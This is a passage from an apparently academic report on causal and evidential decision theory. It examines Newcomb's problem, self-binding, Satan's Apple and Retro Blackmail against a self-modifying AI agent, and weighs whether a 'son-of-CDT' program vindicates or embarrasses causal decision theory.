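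Arbital's longer article, read literally, implies that the designer's agent would cooperate with the second laboratory's agent. The shorter article is more careful, and says that the program acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. The second laboratory's agent meets the first condition but not the second, so on this wording the designer's agent defects.

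The two articles may not really disagree. A contributor to the forum discussion observes that in a causal world, unless the match is a coincidence, two correlated things must either influence one another or have a common cause. If the two laboratories wrote the same program because their staff had read the same textbooks, the common cause existed long before Monday, even though one of its effects appeared on Tuesday, so it is reasonable to say that the correlation formed before installation.

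Suppose instead that the second laboratory reads the designer's published code on Tuesday and may adopt it. Her choice now has some influence on what the other agent does. With the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers her agent's payoff by 1 and the other's cooperation raises it by 2, so she should install cooperation only if doing so raises the chance that the other cooperates by more than one-half. The influence she needs depends on the payoffs, and in Newcomb's problem a tenth of a percentage point was enough.

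### When the agent cannot tell

So far the agent has known what its predictor examined. Often it would not. Let r be the designer's credence, at installation, that a predictor the agent meets will have examined the new program, and suppose that such a predictor is 99% accurate. With credence 1 − r the examination came earlier, and the box is full with some fixed probability q. The two programs are then worth:

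- One box: r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000q
- Both boxes: r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × ($1,000,000q + $1,000)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms containing q and leaves $979,000r − $1,000(1 − r), or $980,000r − $1,000. One-boxing is better if r exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%.

An agent that receives partial evidence needs a separate r for each thing it might observe. Suppose that half of all predictors examined the old program, and that each box has a label stating which version its predictor examined. If 5% of the labels are wrong in each direction, there is a 5% chance that a predictor whose label reads "old version" examined the new one. The designer should have the agent take one box when it sees that label, which gains $48,000 on average. The agent should take both boxes only if fewer than about one in a thousand such labels are wrong.

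In general, r must exceed s / (B(2a − 1)), where s is the sum in the clear box, B the prize in the opaque one and a the predictor's accuracy. With the usual sums, the threshold rises to 0.2% if the predictor is right 75% of the time, and to 5% if it is right 51% of the time. If the prize is only $10,000 and the accuracy is 99%, the threshold is about 10%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent should cooperate only if the copying is more likely than not to have come after installation. So when the prize is a million dollars, an agent in doubt should nearly always act as if the examination came after installation, but not when the payoffs are closer in size.

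The Meta-Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also depends on the agent not knowing when the predictor acts. The predictor either has already filled the box according to its forecast or will watch the agent choose and then fill it accordingly. A second, perfectly reliable predictor announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterward, or the agent will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. If a causal agent expects to take both boxes, it should take one, because its choice will determine the contents. If it expects to take one, it should take both, because the contents are already settled.

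This difficulty doesn't arise for a designer who installs the program before either predictor has examined anything. Whether the first predictor acts before or after the choice, a one-boxing program leads it to fill the box and a two-boxing program leads it to leave the box empty. The agent didn't know whether the predictor had acted before the choice, but the designer only needs to know that the predictor will act after installation.

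### Is the exception worth writing?

Contributors to online forums have disputed whether a causal designer has any reason to write the two-boxing exception for earlier predictions. Some argue that a predictor who reads the agent's code at 6:59 knows what the agent will install at 7:00. The predictor will fill the box if it foresees a plain one-boxing program and leave it empty if it foresees the exception, so adding the exception seems to lose a million dollars to gain a thousand.

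The reply to this objection is that the box is already full or empty by 7:00, so omitting the exception doesn't change its contents. This is right as an account of what CDT recommends. The objection compares programs by how likely the box is to be full given that each is installed, as EDT would, whereas CDT compares them by their effects. Someone may still think EDT's comparison is the better one.

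In one proposal in the forum discussion, a CDT agent that has never thought about such problems meets the predictor while out for a walk and notices that turning itself into a one-boxer goes with a higher payoff. Another contributor gives the same reply, that by the agent's own theory the change would raise its payoff in later Newcomb problems but not in one where the predictor has already decided.

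Another argument is that a causal designer who wants money should build whichever successor will earn the most, and that a successor without the exception will earn more from predictors of both kinds. One proponent later conceded having assumed that the predictor would revise its forecast once the successor existed. The argument succeeds under that assumption, but only because the forecast then responds to installation and no longer counts as made before it. If the predictor does not revise its forecast, building a successor without the exception does not cause the extra earnings.

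The objectors have a better case when the designer's options are limited. One participant in the dispute traced the disagreement to an ambiguity about whether the designer can dictate the new program's decisions in particular cases or can only choose a general decision rule. If the only choices are plain CDT and a rule that always takes one box, a causal designer who expects enough predictions to be made after installation will choose the one-box rule, even though it loses $1,000 on each prediction made before installation.

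Even a designer who can write the exception may decide against it, because its small gain is easily lost. Suppose she expects the two kinds of predictor equally often, but the agent sometimes mistakes a later examination for an earlier one, and the predictor foresees this. Each mistake costs $979,000, so the exception does more harm than good if the agent makes this mistake in more than about one in a thousand of the later cases. The reason to include the exception is much stronger in other problems. Against an old copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is worth 1 in a game where mutual cooperation yields 2, and in Retro Blackmail it saves at least $50 million each time a demand arrives.

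### Installation in stages

People usually change their minds gradually, not in a single moment as this report has so far assumed of installation. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines two followers of CDT, Alice and Bob, who talk over Newcomb's problem and gradually work out a general strategy to commit to. Another commenter, dxu, replies that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before they talked, even if it could foresee how the conversation would end. If the predictor made its forecast after hearing the first half of the conversation, it is less clear whether that forecast counts as made before installation.

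Machine learning systems raise the same difficulty. Suppose engineers train a model in January, a predictor copies it in February, and engineers train it further in March. If the March engineers apply CDT afresh, they will treat the February copy as fixed and train the model to take both boxes from that predictor. The January engineers would have wanted it to take only one. But a predictor who expects the March training to undo the January training will leave the opaque box empty, so the January engineers' choice influences the prediction only to the extent that it survives later training.

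A particular behavior is best understood as installed at the stage when someone settles it in a way that later stages will not reverse. If the January engineers can bind everyone who works on the model afterward, the cut-off stays in January, just as the descendants Arbital describes keep the date of the first rewriting. Otherwise, each round of training by a new causal designer moves the cut-off to a later date.

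There is no standard definition of which predictions count as made before installation. *Understanding Trust*, a paper on whether the properties of an AI design carry over when a system modifies its own code or weights, leaves time and causality out of its formalism. The assumption that a modification affects only the future is instead part of the setup of each decision problem. Anyone applying the causal rule to a real system would have to supply that part of the setup.

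An engineer does not always need to identify the exact moment of installation. Training changes a model through many small adjustments, and a copy made halfway through may carry partial information about how the finished model will behave. When deciding how to continue training, the engineer can estimate how much her decision would change the forecast, using f₁ − f₂ as before. If the predictor will look only at the halfway copy, the difference is zero. At the usual stakes, a chance of about one in a thousand that it will also look at a later copy is enough to favor one-boxing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy taken at an uncertain point in training, the engineer would need to know much more about when the copy was made.

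## The view that the program vindicates causal decision theory

The advice in the two-clause program is older than the nickname son-of-CDT. In 2004 the philosopher Simon Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem*, divided the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has obtained the information used for the forecast. In the first stage, a person can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so she should commit herself to taking one box. In the second, she should take both.

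This line coincides with the program's cut-off. A person following Burgess's advice has to work out which stage she is in and then keep her commitment. The two-clause program is the same advice in a form a machine can carry out.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, lists Burgess among the writers who try to reconcile EDT with two-boxing, so he is not a typical causal decision theorist. Burgess objects that the large expected payoff of one-boxing rests on evidence the agent would have only if she took one box, and that this evidence is hypothetical while she is deliberating. He argues that on whatever evidence she actually has, taking both boxes has the better expected outcome. So one can reach both clauses without starting from the causal formula.

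Someone who thinks the program vindicates CDT holds that the theory gives correct answers to two different questions, one at installation and one in front of the boxes. The agent wants the same things both times, but its choice has different effects, so a theory that ranks options by their effects should give different answers.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin the next afternoon. You keep the money whether or not you drink, so you have a reason to form the intention but, by the afternoon, no reason to carry it out. Burgess thinks both puzzles show that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. A person may be unable to form an intention she expects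 to abandon, but a designer avoids this difficulty because she can program an agent both to have the intention and to carry it out.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers' standard taunt to two-boxers is "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" If rationality is supposed to help people get what they want, two-boxers seem to be the irrational ones, because they win much less.

The usual reply, from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), is that irrational people will get rich if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for irrationality. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He said two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He called the money a "pre-reward", since the predictor pays before the choice and the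 irrational act doesn't cause the payment.

Wells illustrates the reply with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player takes one box every month and becomes very rich, while a green-eyed player takes both and makes $1,000 a month. The blue-eyed player still gives up $1,000 each time, and the green-eyed player could not have done better. Wells concludes that we can judge people's choices by their winnings only if they had the same opportunities. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem did not, because the predictor usually gives one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

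In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow uses a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer named Chloe to try to show what a fair comparison would look like. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so in a long series of games a two-boxer faces a full box a tenth of the time and averages $101,000. A one-boxer facing *those same boxes* would average $100,000. The one-boxer's own series yields an average of $900,000, but two-boxing would have yielded $901,000 there. Chloe has to refine this comparison to handle problems in which leaning toward either option makes the other look better. She concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth one creates in the long run, not how much one has.

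By that measure the causal designer does well. With the Tuesday predictor, installing the one-boxing program instead of the two-boxing one causes the expected contents of the box to rise by $980,000. She also has the same opportunities whichever program she picks, since the predictor has not yet read anything. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept that the taunt is a fair test of programs installed before the prediction, and that CDT passes it, while still rejecting it as a test of acts.

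Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes the disagreement in similar terms but draws a different conclusion. Greene compares decision theory to an experiment in which we have to decide what to vary. If we vary the agent's act and control for everything the act doesn't influence, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If we vary the agent's decision theory before the predictor examines the agent, theories that recommend one-boxing come out far ahead. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that someone with a causal outlook can endorse one-boxing, even when both boxes are transparent. A defender of the two-clause program can agree that a designer should run the second experiment, but its result depends on assigning the theory before the predictor looks.

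Lewis did not think his reply would persuade an opponent. He asked whether everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whichever theory of rationality is true. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that *EDT* condemns. Let p₁ be the agent's credence that the box is full given that she takes one box, and p₂ her credence that it is full given that she takes both. EDT favors one-boxing if p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001.

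- If EDT condemns one-boxing, one-boxers will almost always find the million and two-boxers almost never will. Then p₁ is close to 1 and p₂ close to 0, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all.
- If EDT condemns two-boxing, p₁ is close to 0 and p₂ close to 1, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all.
- If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Then p₁ and p₂ are both close to 0, and EDT prefers two-boxing for the sake of the $1,000.

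Each assumption contradicts itself, so there can be no such predictor. An unexpected outcome can leave a follower of EDT worse off, but when she chooses, she can't expect the choice she thinks irrational to make more money. She can therefore keep treating the two-boxers' poverty as a sign of their mistake, and Lewis concluded that the argument ends in a "standoff". Both camps accept the program's one-boxing clause, so the standoff concerns only the exception for earlier predictions.

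### Satan's Apple

The reply that irrationality is being rewarded helps only when someone is rewarding it. Followers of CDT can also do badly when there is no predictor. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), who are causal decision theorists, defend the theory in one such case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth ½ to her, the next is a quarter and worth ¼, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10.

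Suppose her decision about one piece has no influence on her decisions about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose the Garden anyway, and taking this one gets her more apple. If she is going to take only finitely many, she can take one more without losing the Garden. Taking the first piece is better by ½ in either case, and the same reasoning applies to every other piece. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after the first hundred.

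Arntzenius and colleagues accept that CDT requires all of these choices. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 knows that he can't influence the others, so he should recommend piece 37.

A resolution to stop after a million pieces would not save her, because when the next piece arrived she would have the same reason to take it. She needs a way to bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, CDT would favor doing so over taking the pieces one by one. There is no best number to commit to, since a slightly larger finite number is always slightly better. Her commitment would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each later refusal had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing, she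 would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He adds a restriction to exclude theories designed to exploit the principle, such as one on which agents should do what is best if they can bind themselves and what is worst if they can't.

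The principle also covers an agent who knows that Newcomb's predictor is coming but cannot bind herself beforehand. She will take both boxes and get $1,000. On this view, she has the right theory but lacks a useful ability. An AI that can rewrite its own code has that ability and uses it when it installs the two-clause program.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later study of such cases, examines binding as one possible solution and considers what follows if no solution works. Philosophers often argue that preferences are irrational if they leave a person open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Eve can be exploited in this way even though nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. The study concludes that if the proposed solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. In that case, Eve's losses would not prove that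 she is irrational.

### Deciding and carrying out a plan

A defender of CDT still has to explain why a rational designer would build an agent to do something irrational. Schwarz offers an explanation in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents who knew about the predictor in advance would bind themselves, and so would take one box when the time came. By then they would be carrying out an earlier decision, made for good reasons, rather than deciding what to do. So Schwarz thinks a rational agent might end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

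This may also explain why one-boxing appeals to people who have no sympathy for EDT. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make the million likely to be there. They came to agree that this reasoning favors taking one box even if both boxes are transparent, a case in which EDT recommends taking both. A causal decision theorist can say that these students correctly answered the question of how to design an agent, but mistook it for the question of what someone in front of the boxes should do.

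For a machine, the distinction can't depend on whether the agent thinks at the boxes. The two-clause program may have to think a good deal there, for example to estimate the chance that a predictor read its new code. It still counts as carrying out a plan, because it is working out which clause applies rather than which act would have better effects. If it chose by comparing the effects of each act, it would take both boxes.

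Some will feel that an agent that reasons its way to one box has decided to take it. Schwarz describes how this thought can lead to the view that the agent needn't act blindly, and should deliberately choose whatever acts successful agents are disposed to choose. That view yields FDT and several related theories. A defender of CDT holds instead that the earlier choice to install the program is what justifies the one-boxing.

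### Whether the theory recommends itself

Skyrms's remark about choosing a decision method suggests testing any decision theory by whether it recommends itself. CDT fails this test for an agent that expects to encounter predictors or copies of itself, but Meacham finds that it does better for agents who can bind themselves.

Under his test, a rule recommends itself, given an agent's credences and utilities, if the comprehensive strategies that describe how its followers would behave are among those it ranks highest. He leaves out agents who expect to lose information, change their values or break the rule. An alcoholic, for example, might like the atmosphere at a bar but would start drinking if she went. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, but she should stay at home because she wouldn't stick to it. This mismatch between the best strategy and what she should do doesn't show that the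 rule undermines its own advice.

Even with these exclusions, both theories sometimes fail. CDT ranks a strategy of taking a hundred pieces of Satan's apple far above what its own followers do. EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Its followers take both boxes whatever they see inside and usually get $1,000, while agents who always take one box usually get a million.

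Meacham then adds binding to the model. At each choice, the agent gets an extra act for each comprehensive strategy, which takes her straight to the outcome the strategy would have produced. Eve's options now include "take a hundred pieces and stop". CDT ranks these acts by their effects, as it does any others, and its followers pick one of the best. By CDT's own standard, they do as well as the followers of any other rule. EDT also recommends itself once its followers have these options.

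A causal decision theorist can claim credit for son-of-CDT, because if an agent can install programs, CDT recommends installing this one. Whatever the program earns then results from following CDT. The program looks like a rival that CDT recommends over itself only if we imagine a CDT agent that never changes its own code.

The extra acts are essential here. As Meacham points out, willpower alone would not help, because an agent who stuck to a plan that CDT rejected at some step would no longer be following CDT.

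### Agents who can bind themselves and still end up poor

Meacham sets out these benefits of the Binding Principle but thinks we should reject it. He also shows that it weakens a second defense of CDT against "why ain'cha rich?". Besides saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, causal decision theorists have looked for cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Gibbard and Harper used the transparent boxes, and Frank Arntzenius later proposed a series of ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

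A follower of CDT ignores the announcement because it has no bearing on what her bet can cause. She backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. A follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 on them if she hears that she will win, and lose only $1 on them if she hears that she will lose. She expects to finish $7 behind.

Wells thinks the baseball argument is subtly flawed and offers a replacement in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets you nothing extra. A predictor has forecast which you will do and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expects you to take it for free, and off if it holds the bill and the predictor expects you to pay. In the other two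 cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light. You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

If the predictor is perfect, EDT assigns these values once the light is visible:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If a follower of EDT looks, she will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Favoritism by the predictor can't explain the difference, because the first coin gives everyone the check half the time.

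But if we adopt the Binding Principle, these cases no longer count against EDT. As Meacham argues, a follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to taking one box before seeing inside the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictor. In Wells's game, she would also commit, before seeing the light, to taking the box for free, and would gain $1,000 on average, as a follower of CDT does.

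CDT can't be defended in the same way if Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent is born, because even an agent who can bind herself gets only $1,000 by following CDT. An agent who follows EDT takes one box and gets the million. So under the principle used to defend CDT in Satan's Apple, the objections to EDT fail, but this objection to CDT remains.

One might try to construct a matching case against EDT by supposing that the agent's beliefs reflect what is in the box from the start. A follower of EDT would then also take both boxes and end up poor. Meacham replies that this agent would never have expected one-boxing to make her rich. A follower of CDT does expect one-boxers to end up richer than she will, and takes both boxes anyway.

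The causal decision theorist can answer, as Lewis did, that she could never have got the million and that binding herself to one box would only have cost her $1,000. This answer is consistent, but it leaves her defense relying on two separate excuses. Nobody rewards irrationality in Satan's Apple, so Eve's excuse has to be that she can't bind herself. In the birth case, binding would come too late, so the excuse has to be that she could never have got the million, and Lewis conceded that an evidential decision theorist can consistently reject that claim. A causal decision theorist who relies on the Binding Principle must also stop using the transparent boxes, the baseball bets and Wells's game as evidence against EDT.

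### Whether binding changes the problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle mainly because an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem from one who can't. He compares the principle with an older defense of CDT that relies on randomizing. In Gibbard and Harper's story of Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city a very reliable forecast has named. As soon as he leans toward one city, he has reason to think that Death is there and that he should go to the other. If he could toss a coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving, but in the original story he has almost none. Meacham thinks that if CDT handles the original story badly, how well it would handle the version with the coin is irrelevant.

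He makes the same point about binding with a variant in which the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still in the desert. Walking toward one city makthe man more confident that Death is there, so he keeps turning back toward the other. After four hours he is tired and thirsty, and has to head for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of the cities, but that doesn't help a man who can't bind himself.

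Meacham does accept the weaker principle that we shouldn't blame a decision rule for failing to avoid a bad result if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules can, including one he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells the agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do, as judged by her initial credences and utilities. By following it, Eve could stop after a hundred pieces even if she couldn't bind herself.

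Schwarz accepts the comparison with randomizing but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued that ideally rational agents must be able to randomize, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they must also be able to bind themselves. On this view, Eve and the man in the desert fall short of the ideal that the theory describes. Meacham worries about such a move because we want to know how agents like ourselves should act, and we can't learn that from a theory restricted to agents with special powers.

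A causal decision theorist can also point to the drawbacks of the alternative. Meacham acknowledges that an agent following the evidential version of his cohesive rule takes only one box even when both are transparent, and so leaves $1,000 behind after seeing that the other box is empty. Under the same rule, the alcoholic would go to the bar even though she expects to drink there. He regards these as drawbacks to weigh against CDT's own.

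The objection about changing the problem has less force when the agent is a machine. The designer's problem already includes the option of binding, because her task is to decide what will govern the agent later. CDT handles that problem well by a standard both camps accept, at least for predictions not yet made. But this doesn't show that an agent with no chance to bind itself beforehand should take both boxes. To defend that claim, a causal decision theorist still needs the original argument that the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000.

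## The view that the program embarrasses causal decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, the program's exception for earlier forecasts earns the agent $1,000. Critics of CDT have looked for a case where the exception is expensive and the agent could avoid the expense but declines to. Soares and Fallenstein offer Retro Blackmail as such a case. They think it shows that CDT gives bad advice about which program to install as well as which act to choose.

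### Retro Blackmail

The victim is a wealthy AI system, and the blackmailer is a researcher with a reputation for honesty. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, has a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher uses the original code to forecast whether the agent would give in, and releases a virus only if confident that it would.
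4. If the virus is out, the agent either pays $100 million to have it deactivated or loses $150 million. The researcher would lose $150 million too, and so is cautious at step 3.

The researcher knows about step 2, so the forecast must cover whether and how the original code would lead the agent to rewrite itself, and how the resulting agent would respond to a demand.

Soares and Fallenstein think it is clear that the agent should use step 2 to make itself refuse all such demands. The researcher could then deduce from the original code that the agent was going to do this, and would leave the virus alone, so the agent would lose nothing.

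An agent that follows CDT doesn't do this. The forecast depends on what the original code implies, and nothing the agent does at step 2 can change that. So the agent treats the forecast as fixed and compares its two options under each possible forecast.

| | Forecast: agent would refuse | Forecast: agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Makes itself refuse | $0 | −$150 million |
| Stays able to pay | $0 | −$100 million |

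The agent never does better by making itself refuse to pay, and it does $50 million worse if the researcher expects it to pay. If p is the agent's credence that the researcher expects payment, making itself refuse has an expected cost of $50 million × p. The agent therefore leaves itself able to pay. The researcher, who can also follow this reasoning, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

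The agent would not install any other program that refuses, either. The original code stays the same whatever the agent installs, so a program that refuses these demands always scores $50 million × p less than an otherwise identical program that pays. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that ranks whole policies instead of acts. They find that an agent using it refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays here. The agent would also decline the change if it were offered before the researcher had the code, because it expects future blackmailers to consult the original version.

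The reasoning they would prefer begins with the same facts. The researcher is working out what an instance of the original code would do. That instance will consider the same change on the same grounds and reach the same conclusion. If the agent makes itself refuse, the instance will do the same, and the researcher won't release the virus. The two lines of reasoning differ only in whether they hold the instance's conclusion fixed while varying the agent's own.

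A causal decision theorist can reply that this agent could never have brought about the good outcome. The researcher's evidence was settled as soon as the agent existed, and paying led to the best outcome still available. This is correct, and it shows that the agent did not miscalculate. But the critics accept these causal facts and object to judging the choice by them alone, so the reply mostly restates the disagreement. The claim that the agent should *clearly* make itself refuse has the same weakness, because it assumes a comparison in which the instance's conclusion changes along with the agent's.

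The table doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a dominance argument can't be a neutral test between theories, because every way of working out what would happen has its own notion of dominance. They compare the causal method to imagining that a working calculator, asked for 6288 + 1048, displays 3159 although the sum is still 7336. In their view, an agent using CDT imagines its action changing while the output of its decision procedure stays the same.

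In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine any such thing. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they suppose that your decision procedure selects one box. This is a good answer if the predictor relied on a brain scan, because the scan could have been misleading. It is less convincing if the researcher made the prediction by running the agent's own deterministic program on the same inputs. Causal decision theorists would then have to hold the prediction fixed while varying the agent's decision, which means supposing that two runs of the same program ended differently without a malfunction.

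### Paying to stay vulnerable

In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein ask how much a CDT agent would pay to *avoid* being made immune. Suppose someone is about to install a free patch that would make the agent refuse to pay the researcher. If the agent is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, the patch would increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It would therefore pay any amount under $50 million to prevent the patch, and Soares and Fallenstein use $49 million as their example. After it pays the researcher as well, it has lost $149 million. An agent that would have welcomed the patch would have lost nothing, because the researcher would have foreseen that too.

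The amount the agent would give up depends on p. If it thought the researcher equally likely to expect payment or refusal, it would give up at most $25 million. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent could consistently be certain of what the researcher expects, depending on how one draws the causal graph. If it is sure that the researcher expects payment, it will avoid the patch, and a researcher who knows this will expect payment.

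An agent can also consistently be certain of the opposite, that the researcher expects refusal. It then has nothing to lose by accepting the patch, and if it accepts, the forecast of refusal is correct. But this favorable outcome depends on complete certainty, because any doubt gives the patch an expected loss and no expected gain.

A defender of CDT can say that spending the $49 million is reasonable given what the agent believes, just as someone who knows that a ransom demand is coming might reasonably pay to keep access to her bank account. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the footnote reveals some further irrationality, since the fee follows from the decision to pay at step 4. The result is still awkward, because the agent spends a fortune before anyone has threatened it, just so that it can give in later.

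The defender's stronger reply is that engineers who used CDT and foresaw such a researcher would have made the agent refuse from the start. CDT therefore doesn't recommend building agents that are vulnerable to Retro Blackmail, and to that extent the reply answers the charge.

It has limits, though. Suppose the researcher based the forecast on a study of the engineers that was completed before they began work. The engineers are then in the position the agent was in, and under CDT they should write an agent that pays. And if two laboratories that share no relevant history happened to write the same program, no earlier designer could have helped, because nobody was ever in a position to influence both.

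### A standard that moves and then stops

Soares and Fallenstein trace the problem to the shift in the agent's optimization target that they found in the four-step copying case. The agent's preferences stay the same, but the instruction to maximize expected utility doesn't determine which act is best without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. The causal method gives different answers at different times because things the agent could have influenced become fixed as time passes.

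CDT itself recommends stopping this process as soon as possible, and installing the selected program stops it. From then on, the agent judges its acts by what its choice could have influenced at the moment of installation.

This frozen standard is in some ways harder to defend than the moving one. Much of CDT's appeal is the idea that agents should attend to what their choices can affect. An agent running the two-clause program may leave $1,000 behind on Friday because of a forecast that nothing it does that day can affect. Yet it ignores a forecast made just before installation, even an equally accurate one.

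Suppose one of two identical CDT agents gains access to its own code on Monday, while an administrative delay keeps the other from gaining access until Thursday. A predictor with 99% accuracy scans both on Wednesday, and they reach the boxes on Friday. The first agent takes one box and can expect about $990,000, while the second takes both and can expect about $11,000. They want the same things and face the same kind of predictor, and each is running the program that CDT selected for it. If, ten years later, they meet another predictor who relies on Wednesday's scans, they will still choose differently.

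Carlsmith argues for cooperating with a copy of oneself. In his example, two separated copies receive identical inputs, and each has a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes also appears on the other's board, so neither could make the boards differ, even if offered ten million dollars. Carlsmith concludes that the copies can only both cooperate or both defect, and that the agent should choose the better outcome. He thinks one could make this argument "equally well before the copying or after", so it needs no cut-off. A causal designer, by contrast, would cooperate only if she could settle the matter before the copying.

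One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that once the program exists, only one of the two matching outcomes is consistent with it. If cooperating while the copy defects is ruled out because it is impossible, then one of the matching outcomes should be ruled out too. The objection is sound and weakens the argument from impossibility, because anyone who deliberates has to consider some acts that she will not perform. But it leaves open what the agent should hold fixed when it considers those acts.

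A causal decision theorist can reply to the charge that CDT's standard shifts by saying that a rule about influence should give different advice as the agent loses influence. A traveler who needed to leave home at noon to catch a train has no reason to run for it after it has gone, and nobody would accuse her of changing her standards. This answers the charge of inconsistency, since CDT is the same rule applied to different circumstances. But the comparison doesn't explain why the CDT agent wants to bind its later self, even at considerable sacrifice, when the traveler at noon has no wish to bind her later self to chase a train that has left.

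Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, offers another reply on its behalf. If a powerful being paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, "but the Eiffel Tower stays put". Likewise, an incentive to stop following CDT doesn't prove that CDT is false. Carlsmith thinks critics who appeal to such incentives need to be more specific, perhaps by considering only changes whose advantages are robust, or only problems that count as fair. His point defeats the quick inference from "CDT recommends replacing itself" to "CDT is wrong", but it doesn't help with Retro Blackmail, where critics object that CDT recommends *against* the change.

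The agent first had the power to change itself on the date of installation, so the date isn't entirely arbitrary, and this explains why the two agents in the example have different cut-offs. Someone who already accepts CDT may be satisfied with this, but it gives nobody else a reason to want an agent's conduct to depend on an administrative delay. Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT, CDT's main rival, is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons, so switching to it would not remove the difficulty.

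### Whether the old code had already decided

The critics can seem to want an agent to influence a forecast someone has already made. Carlsmith does describe a kind of control over the past, though he doesn't say the agent causes it. Soares also rejects CDT, but in notes on Carlsmith's essay he objected to describing the alternative this way.

Soares distinguishes a person, with her memories and moods, from the procedure she uses to settle a simple problem. A predictor might be unable to foresee what picture you would draw but easily work out whether you will take one box. You as you are now did not exist when the predictor made the forecast, but the short piece of reasoning that leads you to take one box may well have existed already, and the predictor may have gone through it. Soares therefore says that his decision procedure controls what happens after each instance in which someone or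 something carries it out, but he denies that he personally controls the past.

He illustrates this with arithmetic. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and bets on the result. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime and makes the same check along the way. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, although the calculation and the bet both depended on whether 7 divides 1331.

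Carlsmith replied that the idea still felt somewhat magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self. If his decision procedure were also running in a creature ten light-years away, it would seem to him that he was controlling something very distant. He asked whether Soares didn't control the algorithm's output. Soares answered that the algorithm controls *him*, and that he couldn't make it take two boxes however hard he tried.

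In Retro Blackmail, the researcher's copy of the original code contains the reasoning the agent will use at step 2. On Soares's account, one computation determines both the forecast and the agent's decision about rewriting itself, so the agent doesn't need to affect the past. The critics can therefore answer the objection that they rely on backward causation.

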